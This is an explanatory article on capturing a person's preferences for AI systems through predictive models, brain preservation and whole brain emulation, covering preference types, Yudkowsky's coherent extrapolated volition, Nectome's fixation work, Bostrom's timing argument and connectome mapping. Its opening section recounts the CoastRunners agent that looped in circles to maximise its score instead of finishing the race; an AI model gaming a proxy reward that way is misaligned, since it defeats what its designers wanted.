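# Capturing human preferences by brain emulation, brain preservation or predictive models of people

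## What it means to capture a person's preferences

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs a source of information about what that person wants. Written instructions are the obvious source, but they leave out a lot, because people never put most of what they care about into words and nobody can foresee every case. Researchers have therefore proposed capturing preferences directly from the person. One proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody can yet build one for a human, so brain preservation would store the brain's structure until somebody can. Another proposal is to train a predictive model on a person's words and choices to output what she would say or choose in a given situation.

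Better instructions help only to a limited extent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. The agent got a high score by looping in circles and never finished the race. The score was a proxy for what the designers wanted, and even an almost correct proxy can lead to disaster when a powerful system optimises it.

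Adding more goals to the list leaves the same gap. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines human values as a sum of components, U₁ to U₂₄₅, of which a programmer manages to transfer only the first ten. The system would more or less serve those ten and disregard the other 235, so it might protect people from harm but take away their liberty. The number of components is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not run on utility functions (rules that give every outcome a number, higher for better). His argument requires only that the list is long and that the person writing it cannot know everything on it.

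### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

The word "preference" has several meanings. Stated preferences are what a person says she wants when asked. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from her choices, an approach economists trace to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. Idealised preferences are what she would want after more information, time and reflection.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she knows it, and asks whether the host should refill the bowl. A few added details make all three kinds of preference conflict. Suppose the guest said at the door that she would like a handful, and that dinner, which she did not know about, is twenty minutes away. If she had known and stopped to think, she would have wanted no chips. The host would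 serve a different amount depending on whether they followed her words, her behaviour or her considered wishes.

Kleinberg and his co-authors side with the guest's forward-looking self and treat the impulsive one as an obstacle. That is their choice as modellers and doesn't follow from the empty bowl. Because of this choice, an online platform in their mathematical model can make its users worse off even if it aims only to make them happy, when it treats time spent as a sign of happiness.

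Studies have also measured differences between what people say matters to them and what predicts their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what users said made them want help from an AI system with what predicted their actual choices. Users ranked urgency first, at a mean rank of 2.06, but its correlation with their choices was about zero. Effort, with a mean rank of 2.18, had the strongest correlation, 0.597. Because the two ranks are so close, users mostly failed to notice that effort mattered a good deal and urgency hardly at all, rather than reversing their importance. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave when choosing and in 66% of the accounts they gave afterwards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a related mismatch by estimating, from people's decisions, how much weight each feature of a case had carried.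 Participants whose decisions depended on very few features still reported more of them as relevant.

None of the three kinds of preference is a safe default. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people do not always state their preferences honestly, and that the phrasing of a question can change their answer. Choices give information only about situations people have faced, so they are a poor guide to emergencies, as Gabriel notes. They also reflect addiction, ignorance and, in people who have had little, low expectations. Idealised preferences avoid some of these errors, but nobody can observe them, and someone has to decide how to correct people's actual preferences. Even a fully informed person could have cruel or self-destructive aims.

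Another difficulty is who sets the conditions, since calm, full information and plenty of time may not be neutral. Franklin and colleagues argue that a taste for calm deliberation is itself a preference about one's preferences, and that some people may feel their true wishes emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Idealising such a person's preferences under the standard conditions would remove the wishes she identifies with.

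A more fundamental disagreement is whether preferences are stored in the head at all. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) draws on the economist Charles Plott's view that people discover their needs through reflection and practice, which implies that the preferences already exist. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. If they are right, a complete and accurate list of someone's preferences on a given day could still be the wrong thing to copy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for fine-tuning language models because they still treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

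### A person as a function

If people work out what they want as occasions arise, a faithful copy has to include whatever does the working out. A compact way to say this is to describe a person as a function. Its inputs are her past experience, h, and the situation in front of her, s; its output is an action or a judgment, a:

f(h, s) = a

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the same object is called a "policy". *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy, in its most general form, as the probability of each action given the entire history so far. Simpler policies depend only on the present state. A policy that describes a person has to include the history, because someone who has lost a house to a flood will hear a question about a river differently from someone who has not. It should also use probabilities,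 since the same person may answer the same question differently on two days.

A stated preference is an output of the function when the situation is a question, and a revealed preference is inferred from its outputs when the situation is a choice. Idealised preferences would come from running the function on inputs that never occurred, such as a history in which the person learned more facts and had another month to think.

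A person's behaviour alone doesn't show which of her actions reflect her values and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person's policy into a reward function, which holds what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her rationality and bias. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and output that behaviour regardless.

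The party guest may want chips and be good at getting them. She may instead want to avoid chips and always fail, or want nothing at all while her hand moves anyway. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not identify the correct account, because some absurd ones are simpler. The observer therefore has to assume something about how her wants and actions connect. People make such assumptions constantly, and they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

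### What one might copy

An invented case can help compare the methods. Ruth Kessler owns land along a river, and an AI system manages it under a standing instruction to do as she would want. Then she dies, or a stroke leaves her unable to communicate. A year later the county asks to flood her lower field in wet winters, and the system must answer yes or no. Flooding the field would protect the village downstream but destroy the orchard her husband planted. Nobody ever asked her about this. She used to tell friends that neighbours come first, but she also turned down two good offers for the orchard. She never saw the county's new flood maps.

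**Emulation** aims to reproduce the whole function. It needs a connectome (a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses between them) and data from the brain on whatever else determines how those neurons respond. Nobody has to decide beforehand which parts of Ruth matter, because an operator could show the emulation the flood maps and ask what it prefers. But the emulation would have her habits and blind spots as well as her values, and if she was grieving when the data were collected, it would be grieving too. It would also leave out anything outside her brain, including the friends she might have telephoned before deciding. Someone else would still have to choose what to show the emulation and how long to let it think, which again raises the question of how to idealise her preferences.

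**Extraction** tries to recover only the values inside the function. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for this: a reward function is generally much shorter than a policy, transfers better to new environments, and allows a system to outperform the person it learned from. A system that had learned how much Ruth cared about the trees and the village might find a plan she would never have thought of, such as moving the younger trees uphill.

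The data can be Ruth's behaviour or a model of her brain, but inferring her values from behaviour requires an added assumption about how those values produced it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores one such assumption, that the observer knows what the person wanted in some tasks. The observer uses those tasks to estimate her biases, then infers her goals in the others. Ruth's tax returns might qualify if we can safely assume that she wanted to pay what she owed and no more, but her biases about money may not resemble her biases about an orchard. Extraction also tends to lose the way she weighs things that share no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that using a single utility number assumes complete preferences, and Ruth may not have ranked the orchard against the village until someone made her choose.

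**Prediction** aims only to match the function's outputs on the questions that matter. The data can be letters, purchases, votes and survey answers, often with records from other people added. Many recommender systems are already built on the assumption that a user's tastes resemble those of others who behave similarly. No one has to scan a brain or settle what Ruth's values were. A tester can hold back some of her known answers and count how many the model gets right. Extraction can't be checked this way because nobody has the true values to compare against. But prediction leaves out the process behind the answers. The county's question resembles little in Ruth's record, so a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the model would get this one right. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a model is used differ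 from those in its training data.

A working emulation would predict a person's choices when run, and it would provide far more material for extracting their values than a box of their letters. A predictor that answers a thousand questions correctly doesn't reveal the mechanism behind the person's answers, and by the argument about planners and rewards, it doesn't reveal their values either.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and its successors

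Yudkowsky set out the ambition behind much of this work in a 2004 essay for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To work out a volition in harder cases, an AI system would start from knowledge of the person, which could be a complete readout of his brain state or an approximate model of his mind. Either emulation or prediction could therefore provide the input. The "dynamic" is Yudkowsky's term for the procedure that turns this knowledge into a volition, and he describes its workings as "something complicated".

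Coherent extrapolated volition applies the procedure to humankind. It is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in one another's company. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, and thinking faster would improve plans that need another week's thought. Being more the people we wished we were matters if Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. Extrapolation should find that he would come to reject the plan. Developing together matters because a person who reasons alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from one who argues with others. "Coherent" means that the system acts only on wishes the extrapolated people share, taking into account how strongly they hold them as well as how many people do, so the firm wishes of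 10% might block the muddled wishes of 60%. The result is only a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong, and Ruth's case could show any of them. Spread means that the procedure returns yes or no depending on small accidents along the way. Muddle means that she would regret whichever answer she gave. Distance is how much explaining it would take before the Ruth of today agreed with the answer. When spread and muddle are too high, his system must leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

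Yudkowsky recommends a stricter rule between friends, that one should stop extrapolating when the other would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Ruth cannot disagree, so an AI system deciding for her lacks this safeguard.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* challenges long-distance extrapolation by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who cares about the hunt and becoming chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in a puzzle about cellular automata. Enough learning might turn the hunter into the scientist, but it is hard to say in what sense the scientist's wishes were the hunter's all along. Yudkowsky himself raises the same worry when he asks whether today's Fred would recognise his educated successors, and he adds that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. The objection has much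 less force against modest extrapolations. Centuries of reflection might make Ruth a different person, but showing her the flood maps just changes what she knows about a field.

Later authors worked on the parts that the essay left open. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covered the engineering of whole brain emulation. Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" refers to any scheme that specifies an AI's goal as the output of a process, such as a person's reflection. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defined such a goal precisely, though Christiano doubted that it solved the problem of controlling AI. More recently, researchers have turned to replicas, which are language models that receive data about one person and answer as that person would, without a brain scan.

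## Preserving a brain so that its contents can be read later

When Ruth Kessler dies, her AI system can still use her letters and habits, but the brain that produced them starts to decay. Preserving her brain would postpone the hard part of capturing her preferences until somebody can read or emulate it. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much of the brain's structure survives preservation and how much of the person that structure contains. Researchers can study both questions now.

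### Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation

The best-tested method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, combines chemical fixation with storage at very low temperatures. Neuroscientists can fix brain tissue almost instantly with aldehydes such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, but they had no way to keep a whole brain intact for a century. Cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain indefinitely, but the preparation damaged it. Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy published the combined method in 2015. Song, who now runs the preservation company Nectome, describes the work in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). In the laboratory, the procedure starts with an animal that is unconscious but alive.

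1. A surgeon connects pumps to the arteries that feed the brain. The pumps take over from the heart and wash out the blood, so the brain has oxygen almost until the chemicals arrive.
2. The pumps send glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It enters cells within seconds and ties their proteins to one another. After about a minute the inside of each cell has set into a gel that holds nearly everything in place.
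3. A cryoprotectant, which works like antifreeze, follows slowly. Cryoprotectants draw water out of cells, and a fast dose would crush them, but fixed tissue can wait. Song found this the hardest step, because long pumping alone did not get enough of the chemical past the barrier between the blood and the brain.
4. The operator cools the brain. In the original protocol the water hardens like glass instead of forming ice crystals, a process called vitrification. Nectome now plans to store people at −32°C, relying on the fixative to hold the structure and the cryoprotectant to prevent ice.

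Nectome's scientists estimate that key molecules stored at about −35°C might degrade by as little as 0.1% in roughly 6,000 years, according to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026). They projected this from chemistry, and nobody has tested it. Direct evidence covers only much shorter storage times.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started in 2010, had offered $100,000 for a method like this. An entrant had to preserve the connectome of a whole mammal brain in a form likely to last at least a hundred years. Song won the small-mammal prize with a rabbit in 2016 and the large-mammal prize with a pig in 2018.

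Hayworth watched for three days while she preserved, vitrified and rewarmed both brains, and he put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and scanned the samples himself, using an electron microscope that builds a three-dimensional image layer by layer. Its resolution was 8 or 16 nanometres, and a synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who maps connectomes, followed neurons through the images to check that they could trace synapses back to their cells. Researchers call a brain that passes this test "connectomically traceable".

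Nobody can image a whole pig brain in such detail, so Hayworth took random samples from different regions. The foundation put many of the images online in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. The judges found that the wiring had survived everywhere they examined. They did not look for a memory, and both animals had been alive when the pumps started.

### Cryonics without fixation, and fixation without freezing

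In ordinary cryonics, staff replace the blood with cryoprotectant, without using a fixative, and cool the body to −196°C in liquid nitrogen. This can prevent ice, but the brain shrinks as the cryoprotectant pulls water out of it. In a 2026 study, researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine vitrified rabbit brains and found no visible ice damage, but the shrinkage obscured the anatomy. Samples of human cortex treated the same way had dehydrated but mostly intact cells and synapses, according to an abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

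Diluting the cryoprotectant partly reversed the shrinkage. A review of the study, *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, found that the rabbit images improved but still did not show clearly traceable connections. The connections may well be there, squeezed too tightly to trace under a microscope, but nobody has demonstrated this. Slow freezing preserves brains less well. The same review describes rabbit brains frozen slowly with glycerol, in which large ice cavities had distorted the tissue.

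Without fixative, preserved cells may work again. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren* reports that vitrified mouse brain tissue could send and respond to electrical signals after several days in storage. Some processes involved in forming memories also still worked in a region important for learning. Someone who hopes to be revived in their own body might reasonably prefer this method. For someone who only wants to read the brain, being able to trace the cells matters more than whether they work, and there is better evidence that fixation keeps them traceable.

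Fluid storage saves money by avoiding very low temperatures. Brain banks routinely fix a brain and keep it in preservative at room or refrigerator temperature, where its visible structure lasts for years or decades, but *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* notes that the antibodies used to identify molecules gradually stop binding to them. Fluid storage may therefore be good enough if a future reader needs only the wiring, but not if they need to know which molecules were at each synapse.

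A fixed brain can also be soaked in cryoprotectant and then frozen. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* tracked the cryoprotectant with CT scans and found that it took about ten months to spread evenly through a human brain. Brains frozen too early showed what looked like ice damage.

### The minutes after death

The law does not let anyone start the prize-winning procedure on a living patient, so it is not available to people. Where medical aid in dying is legal, a terminally ill person can take the lethal drugs herself, but the preservation team must wait until she is legally dead. By then her brain is without oxygen, and its blood vessels soon stop letting fluid through, so the fixative cannot reach every part.

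Song originally hoped that a team would have two hours after a death. She tried the procedure on the body of a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, about 90 minutes after he died. Song calls his brain the best-preserved whole human brain she has ever seen, but some regions took up no fluid. Even in a better region, there was swelling around the capillaries and the tissue looked blurred, and Hayworth did not think anyone could trace it.

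She and her colleagues then worked out how long a delay a brain can tolerate. Their preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), reports preserving pig brains in a traceable state and puts the limit at about 14 minutes between cardiac arrest and the start of blood washout. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports clear cellular breakdown in brains whose perfusion began closer to 18 minutes after cardiac arrest. Nectome has set itself a limit of 12 minutes. Its fastest surgery on a pig took four and a half minutes, and a blood thinner given before death helps keep the vessels open. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and the time of death is easier to control for a laboratory pig than for a person.

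Andrew Critch, an outsider who co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has checked a similar procedure on a rat. He watched Song wait five minutes after the animal's heart stopped and then preserve it over nine hours. She kept one half of the brain at −32°C and the other at 60°C overnight. She equates the night at 60°C to at least a week at room temperature. Critch picked four slices from each half at random and sent them to a university microscopy laboratory. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged all of the tissue traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment. The eight good slices are encouraging, but parts of the brain could still be poorly preserved. Even if 31% of the slices had been poor, eight random picks would all have been good about one time in twenty.

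Some structure survives much longer delays. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a brain that pathologists removed 20 hours after death and soaked in fixative for two weeks. They could still see synapses under the microscope, but the tissue between the cells was full of holes. Someone examining such a brain might find many synapses but be unable to tell which neurons they had connected.

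Cooling reduces some of the molecular damage. Technology Networks' *Keeping Brains Cool Could Transform Neuroscience Research* describes a study in which six hours at room temperature changed which genes were active in brain tissue, while six hours at 4°C did not. The study measured gene activity, so it does not show how long the connections between neurons last in a refrigerator.

Companies have responded to these limits in different ways. According to *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), Nectome is selling in advance a procedure it plans to perform in Oregon, only for people who use medical aid in dying. Hoodline reported in May 2026 that the company intended to invite terminally ill volunteers within months, and that they would have to donate their bodies to research. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation at $45,000, most of which pays for flying technicians to wherever the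 patient has died. Sparks can therefore take people whom Nectome would turn away, but if Nectome's experiments are right, preservation will come too late to keep many of their brains traceable. Ruth could not have used Nectome's procedure, because a stroke that left her unable to communicate would also have left her unable to request aid in dying.

### What a fixed brain still holds

A perfectly traceable brain is useful as a record of Ruth only if the traceable structure holds what made her Ruth. The usual argument is that memories lasting years must depend on something in the brain that also lasts years, and Song gathers the evidence that this is mainly the synapses. Synapses often double or halve in size during learning. Experimenters have labelled the synapses that changed as an animal formed a memory and reset only those, which erased that memory but spared others formed shortly before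 and after. Other experimenters have created false memories by artificially strengthening synapses.

The brain's electrical activity stops at death, and no fixative preserves it, but evidence from surgery suggests that long-term memories can survive without it. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient to about 16°C and stop the circulation for up to an hour. Electrical activity in the brain ceases, yet patients wake with their long-term memories. The operation doesn't use aldehyde fixatives, so whether fixation itself causes damage is a separate question.

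The evidence on what fixation preserves comes from comparing tissue before and after. Researchers have photographed a neuron in a living mouse, fixed the brain, and found the same neuron with the same synapses under an electron microscope. Another group used antibodies to look for 62 kinds of synaptic protein in fixed tissue and found all of them. A 1984 study reported that liver samples lost 1.7% of their protein when fixed with glutaraldehyde, but Song suspects this was a measurement error.

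Fixation might still lose some rare molecule that nobody knows to be essential. Song responds that brains store information redundantly because their parts keep wearing out. For example, the strength of a synapse depends partly on its AMPA receptors, proteins that respond to a chemical signal from the neighbouring neuron. Half of these receptors are gone after about 30 hours, but a synapse can stay stable for years because other proteins keep replacing them in the right number. If the receptors in a preserved brain couldn't be counted, their number could be estimated from those other proteins or from the size of the synapse. Redundancy makes it less likely that losing one kind of molecule would destroy essential information, but the brain might still rely on a mechanism that biologists haven't discovered.

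Song also proposes a standard for judging preservation before anyone can revive or read a brain. Suppose x and y are two possible versions of a person, and P(x) and P(y) are the brains that preservation produces from them. Preservation is adequate if

x and y behave differently ⇒ P(x) ≠ P(y)

where the difference in behaviour must last for more than 24 hours. A version of Song who remembers a different password is a different x, so her preserved brain must differ too. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. By this standard Ruth's grief would have to survive, but a bad mood that passed by the next morning would not.

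The standard requires only that the difference still exist somewhere in the tissue. Song concedes that a process that encrypted the brain would also meet it, though she argues that fixation is too local and predictable to have that effect. She compares preservation with the San Diego Frozen Zoo, which began storing animal cells in 1975, long before anybody could clone a mammal, and whose samples scientists are now starting to use. The comparison is somewhat generous, because biologists had already deciphered the genetic code by 1975, and nobody has an equivalent code for reading memories from synapses, let alone preferences.

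The Brain Preservation Foundation, which awarded Song the prizes, is more cautious than she is. It says the connectome alone may not be enough, because molecules at the synapses and chemical tags on the DNA may also affect memory. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation appears to preserve those too, but neuroscientists have not reached a consensus that it preserves useful human memories, and they agree even less about whether it preserves personality and emotion. This is a serious gap for capturing preferences, because Ruth's system depends more on how much she cared about the orchard than on her memory of the day her husband planted it.

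The foundation's position statement says that researchers have recovered only simple memories from preserved animal brains, and that the foundation does not currently support offering any preservation method to patients. Song admits that she is biased in favour of preservation. A convincing demonstration would be to preserve an animal, read a complex memory from its brain, and check it against what the animal had learned.

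Until then there are expert guesses. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University who has written a book in favour of preservation, has worked with colleagues to survey members of two professions. The neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories.

The second survey, in October 2025, covered 334 American physicians. According to epocrates, a medical information service, 150 worked in primary care and 184 in specialties ranging from neurosurgery to palliative care. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* reports that their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation, under the right conditions, "could retain sufficient neural information for future revival".

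The doctors' one-in-four estimate covered only whether the information would be there, not whether the person could be revived. Somebody would still have to store the brain, learn to read it and bring the person back. Neither question the doctors answered was about values. Zeleznikow-Johnston says that doctors who have thought about preservation and regularly care for dying patients tend to be more receptive. Experience may have persuaded them, or people who like the idea may spend more time thinking about it.

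### A record for a later reader

If a preserved brain still holds the relevant information, later researchers with better instruments and a better theory of what to look for could choose what to read from it. That is an advantage over any predictive model trained today, which contains only what its builders knew how to collect.

A preserved brain would have to be stored until it could be read. Nectome says a fixed body stays stable for months at room temperature, so a broken freezer need not be a disaster, though the company's bankruptcy might be. Nectome asks its clients whether, if it is about to lose custody of them, it should cremate them or try to have someone else keep them preserved. A commenter on Song's essay was frightened by the idea of being handed over, because people who had never known him, and might not like him, would hold a version of his mind that they could copy.

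The reader would then need to scan the tissue in nanometre detail and interpret the scan. Scanning may destroy the brain, so there may be only one attempt. Nectome lets clients forbid destructive uploading, postpone it for 100 years, or allow it only after 1,000 other people have been uploaded and were happy with the result. These options are about revival. Ruth might be happy to be revived but still object to a stranger searching her brain to settle a dispute about a field, and the options Nectome describes don't cover such a search.

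Preservation also helps only if someone later wants to know what Ruth thought. Her brain may become readable long after everyone who remembers her is dead, when a court or an AI system would have little reason to spend money on her opinion. Preservation also cannot help with decisions made before brains can be read, and the county wants its answer this year. The system therefore has to use some other source, most likely a predictor. If the predictor was wrong, a later reading could at best reveal the error after the orchard was gone.

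### Preservation as a reason to wait

Preservation could also affect the future of human values indirectly, by changing how quickly people want to build advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI system far more capable than any human might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Nick Bostrom examines how much risk people now alive should accept to have such a system. He compares building it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

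In his simplest case a person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives and does what people want, her risk of dying falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old and stays there, which gives her about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Let p be the probability that it goes wrong. Going ahead gives her more expected years when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or, rearranged,

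p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

She should therefore accept almost any gamble short of certain death. This conclusion depends on counting only people who already exist and on valuing her thousandth year as much as her next one. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept far less risk. Bostrom explores the argument without recommending that anyone speed up AI.

In August 2026 a supporter of brain preservation used the same reasoning to argue for waiting. The gamble on superintelligence looks attractive because the alternative is certain death, so a real chance of revival should make people less willing to take it. To estimate how much less, we can extend Bostrom's calculation by letting q be the probability that every step works, from preservation at the deathbed to a revived life of 1,400 years. A person who forgoes superintelligence then expects to live 40 + 1,400q years, and the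 break-even risk falls to about 97% − q. If q is 25%, she should still accept a risk of up to 72%.

That is a large change, but it would stop almost nobody. The more realistic choice is between building superintelligence now and building it more safely later. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and someone with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year delay. If we count only her chance of reaching the long life, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by at least about 2.1 percentage points. With preservation at q = 25%, a cut of about 1.5 points is enough.

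The argument is weakest for people who are already dying, whose deaths are the reason for hurrying, because preservation has to be much more reliable for waiting to be their better choice. If someone has a 90% chance of dying during that year, going ahead now gives her an 80% chance of the long life. Waiting gives her at most 32.5%, even if the delay removes all the risk from AI. She should prefer to wait only if q is above roughly 78%, which is far higher than the doctors' median estimate for preserving the information alone.

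Its supporters can reply that q depends on what AI can do. An AI system that could reverse ageing could probably also restore a well-preserved brain, so anyone optimistic enough to rush should be optimistic about revival too. This argument has some force for brains that meet Nectome's standard, but much less for a brain that went 20 hours without fixative, because even a very capable AI could not recover any information lost in that time.

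Few people have sought preservation so far. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts that Robert Ettinger, who popularised cryonics in the 1960s, thought it might become the universal standard for end-of-life care within five years. The Cryonics Institute, which he founded in 1976, now stores a little over 250 people. When Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome in 2018, he was 25th on its waiting list. The Brain Preservation Foundation cites surveys in which between 1% and 20% of people say they would want the option, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything. People who refuse preservation still have as much reason to hurry as they did before it was available.

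Wider uptake might not slow the companies much either. According to the August argument, their leaders are more likely to be motivated by money and power than by fear of death, and saving the dying is mainly a respectable reason to give in public. Preservation would weaken that reason somewhat. People who are dying now would also have to trust that whoever controls the technology later will make the effort to revive them, and they could not insist on it once they were in storage.

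## Scanning a brain and running it as a program

Suppose Ruth Kessler's brain reached storage in good condition, and somebody now wants to run it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into steps that researchers still follow. A team would image the tissue, trace its neurons and synapses, give each one a working model, and run all the models together on a computer. It would then connect the program to a body and a world, and check it against the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on each step since 2008 and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards the goal.

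### What the program has to copy

Both groups distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the brain as a state x that changes from moment to moment. An update rule u takes the current state and the inputs i and gives the next state, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs o:

x(t+1) = u(x(t), i(t))

o(t) = g(x(t))

Another system simulates the brain if it starts in a matching state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. To emulate the brain, it must also have the same update rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. When we described Ruth as a function, her history was a separate input. Here, the starting state must contain all the effects of that history, so any effects the scan misses will be absent from the program.

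Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, accepts that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some human behaviour using a different architecture.

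No emulation could match the original brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state would grow until the emulation and the brain diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore only require the errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation would do something the original might have done.

They also argue that a team could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. The team would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This works only if the brain has what they call scale separation, a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have it, so a programmer can copy what a chip does without tracking its electrons, but turbulent water lacks it because small eddies change the large ones. If brains resemble turbulent water in this respect,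 emulation is probably infeasible.

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table gives its estimates for running one human brain in real time at the eight levels for which both figures could be calculated. From level 4 onward, each level adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
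|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
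| 8. Protein states | How proteins combine into complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Protein locations | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The level 5 estimate is based on dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ short compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per time step, and there are 10,000 steps a second, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second. The estimates are rough. The inputs listed for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total.

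Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two hoped that a coarser model would do, and two suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought that only models at level 4 or finer could capture what makes one brain different from another, so a coarser model might think like a human being but not like Ruth in particular.

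### From tissue to a wiring map

Laboratories usually cut a chemically preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes. The microscopes have to resolve details of a few nanometres because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes.

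Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has had one since 1986. In October 2024 a consortium of 127 institutions published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has over 140,000 neurons, as Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish but were still proofreading the results when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

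Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which gathers the views of MIT brain researchers, the fly brain took six years to map and researchers expect the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

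The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so mapping them all would cost over $8 trillion at the zebrafish price and about $86 billion at the projected one. The projection assumes that methods developed on small brains will work on large ones, although mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled.

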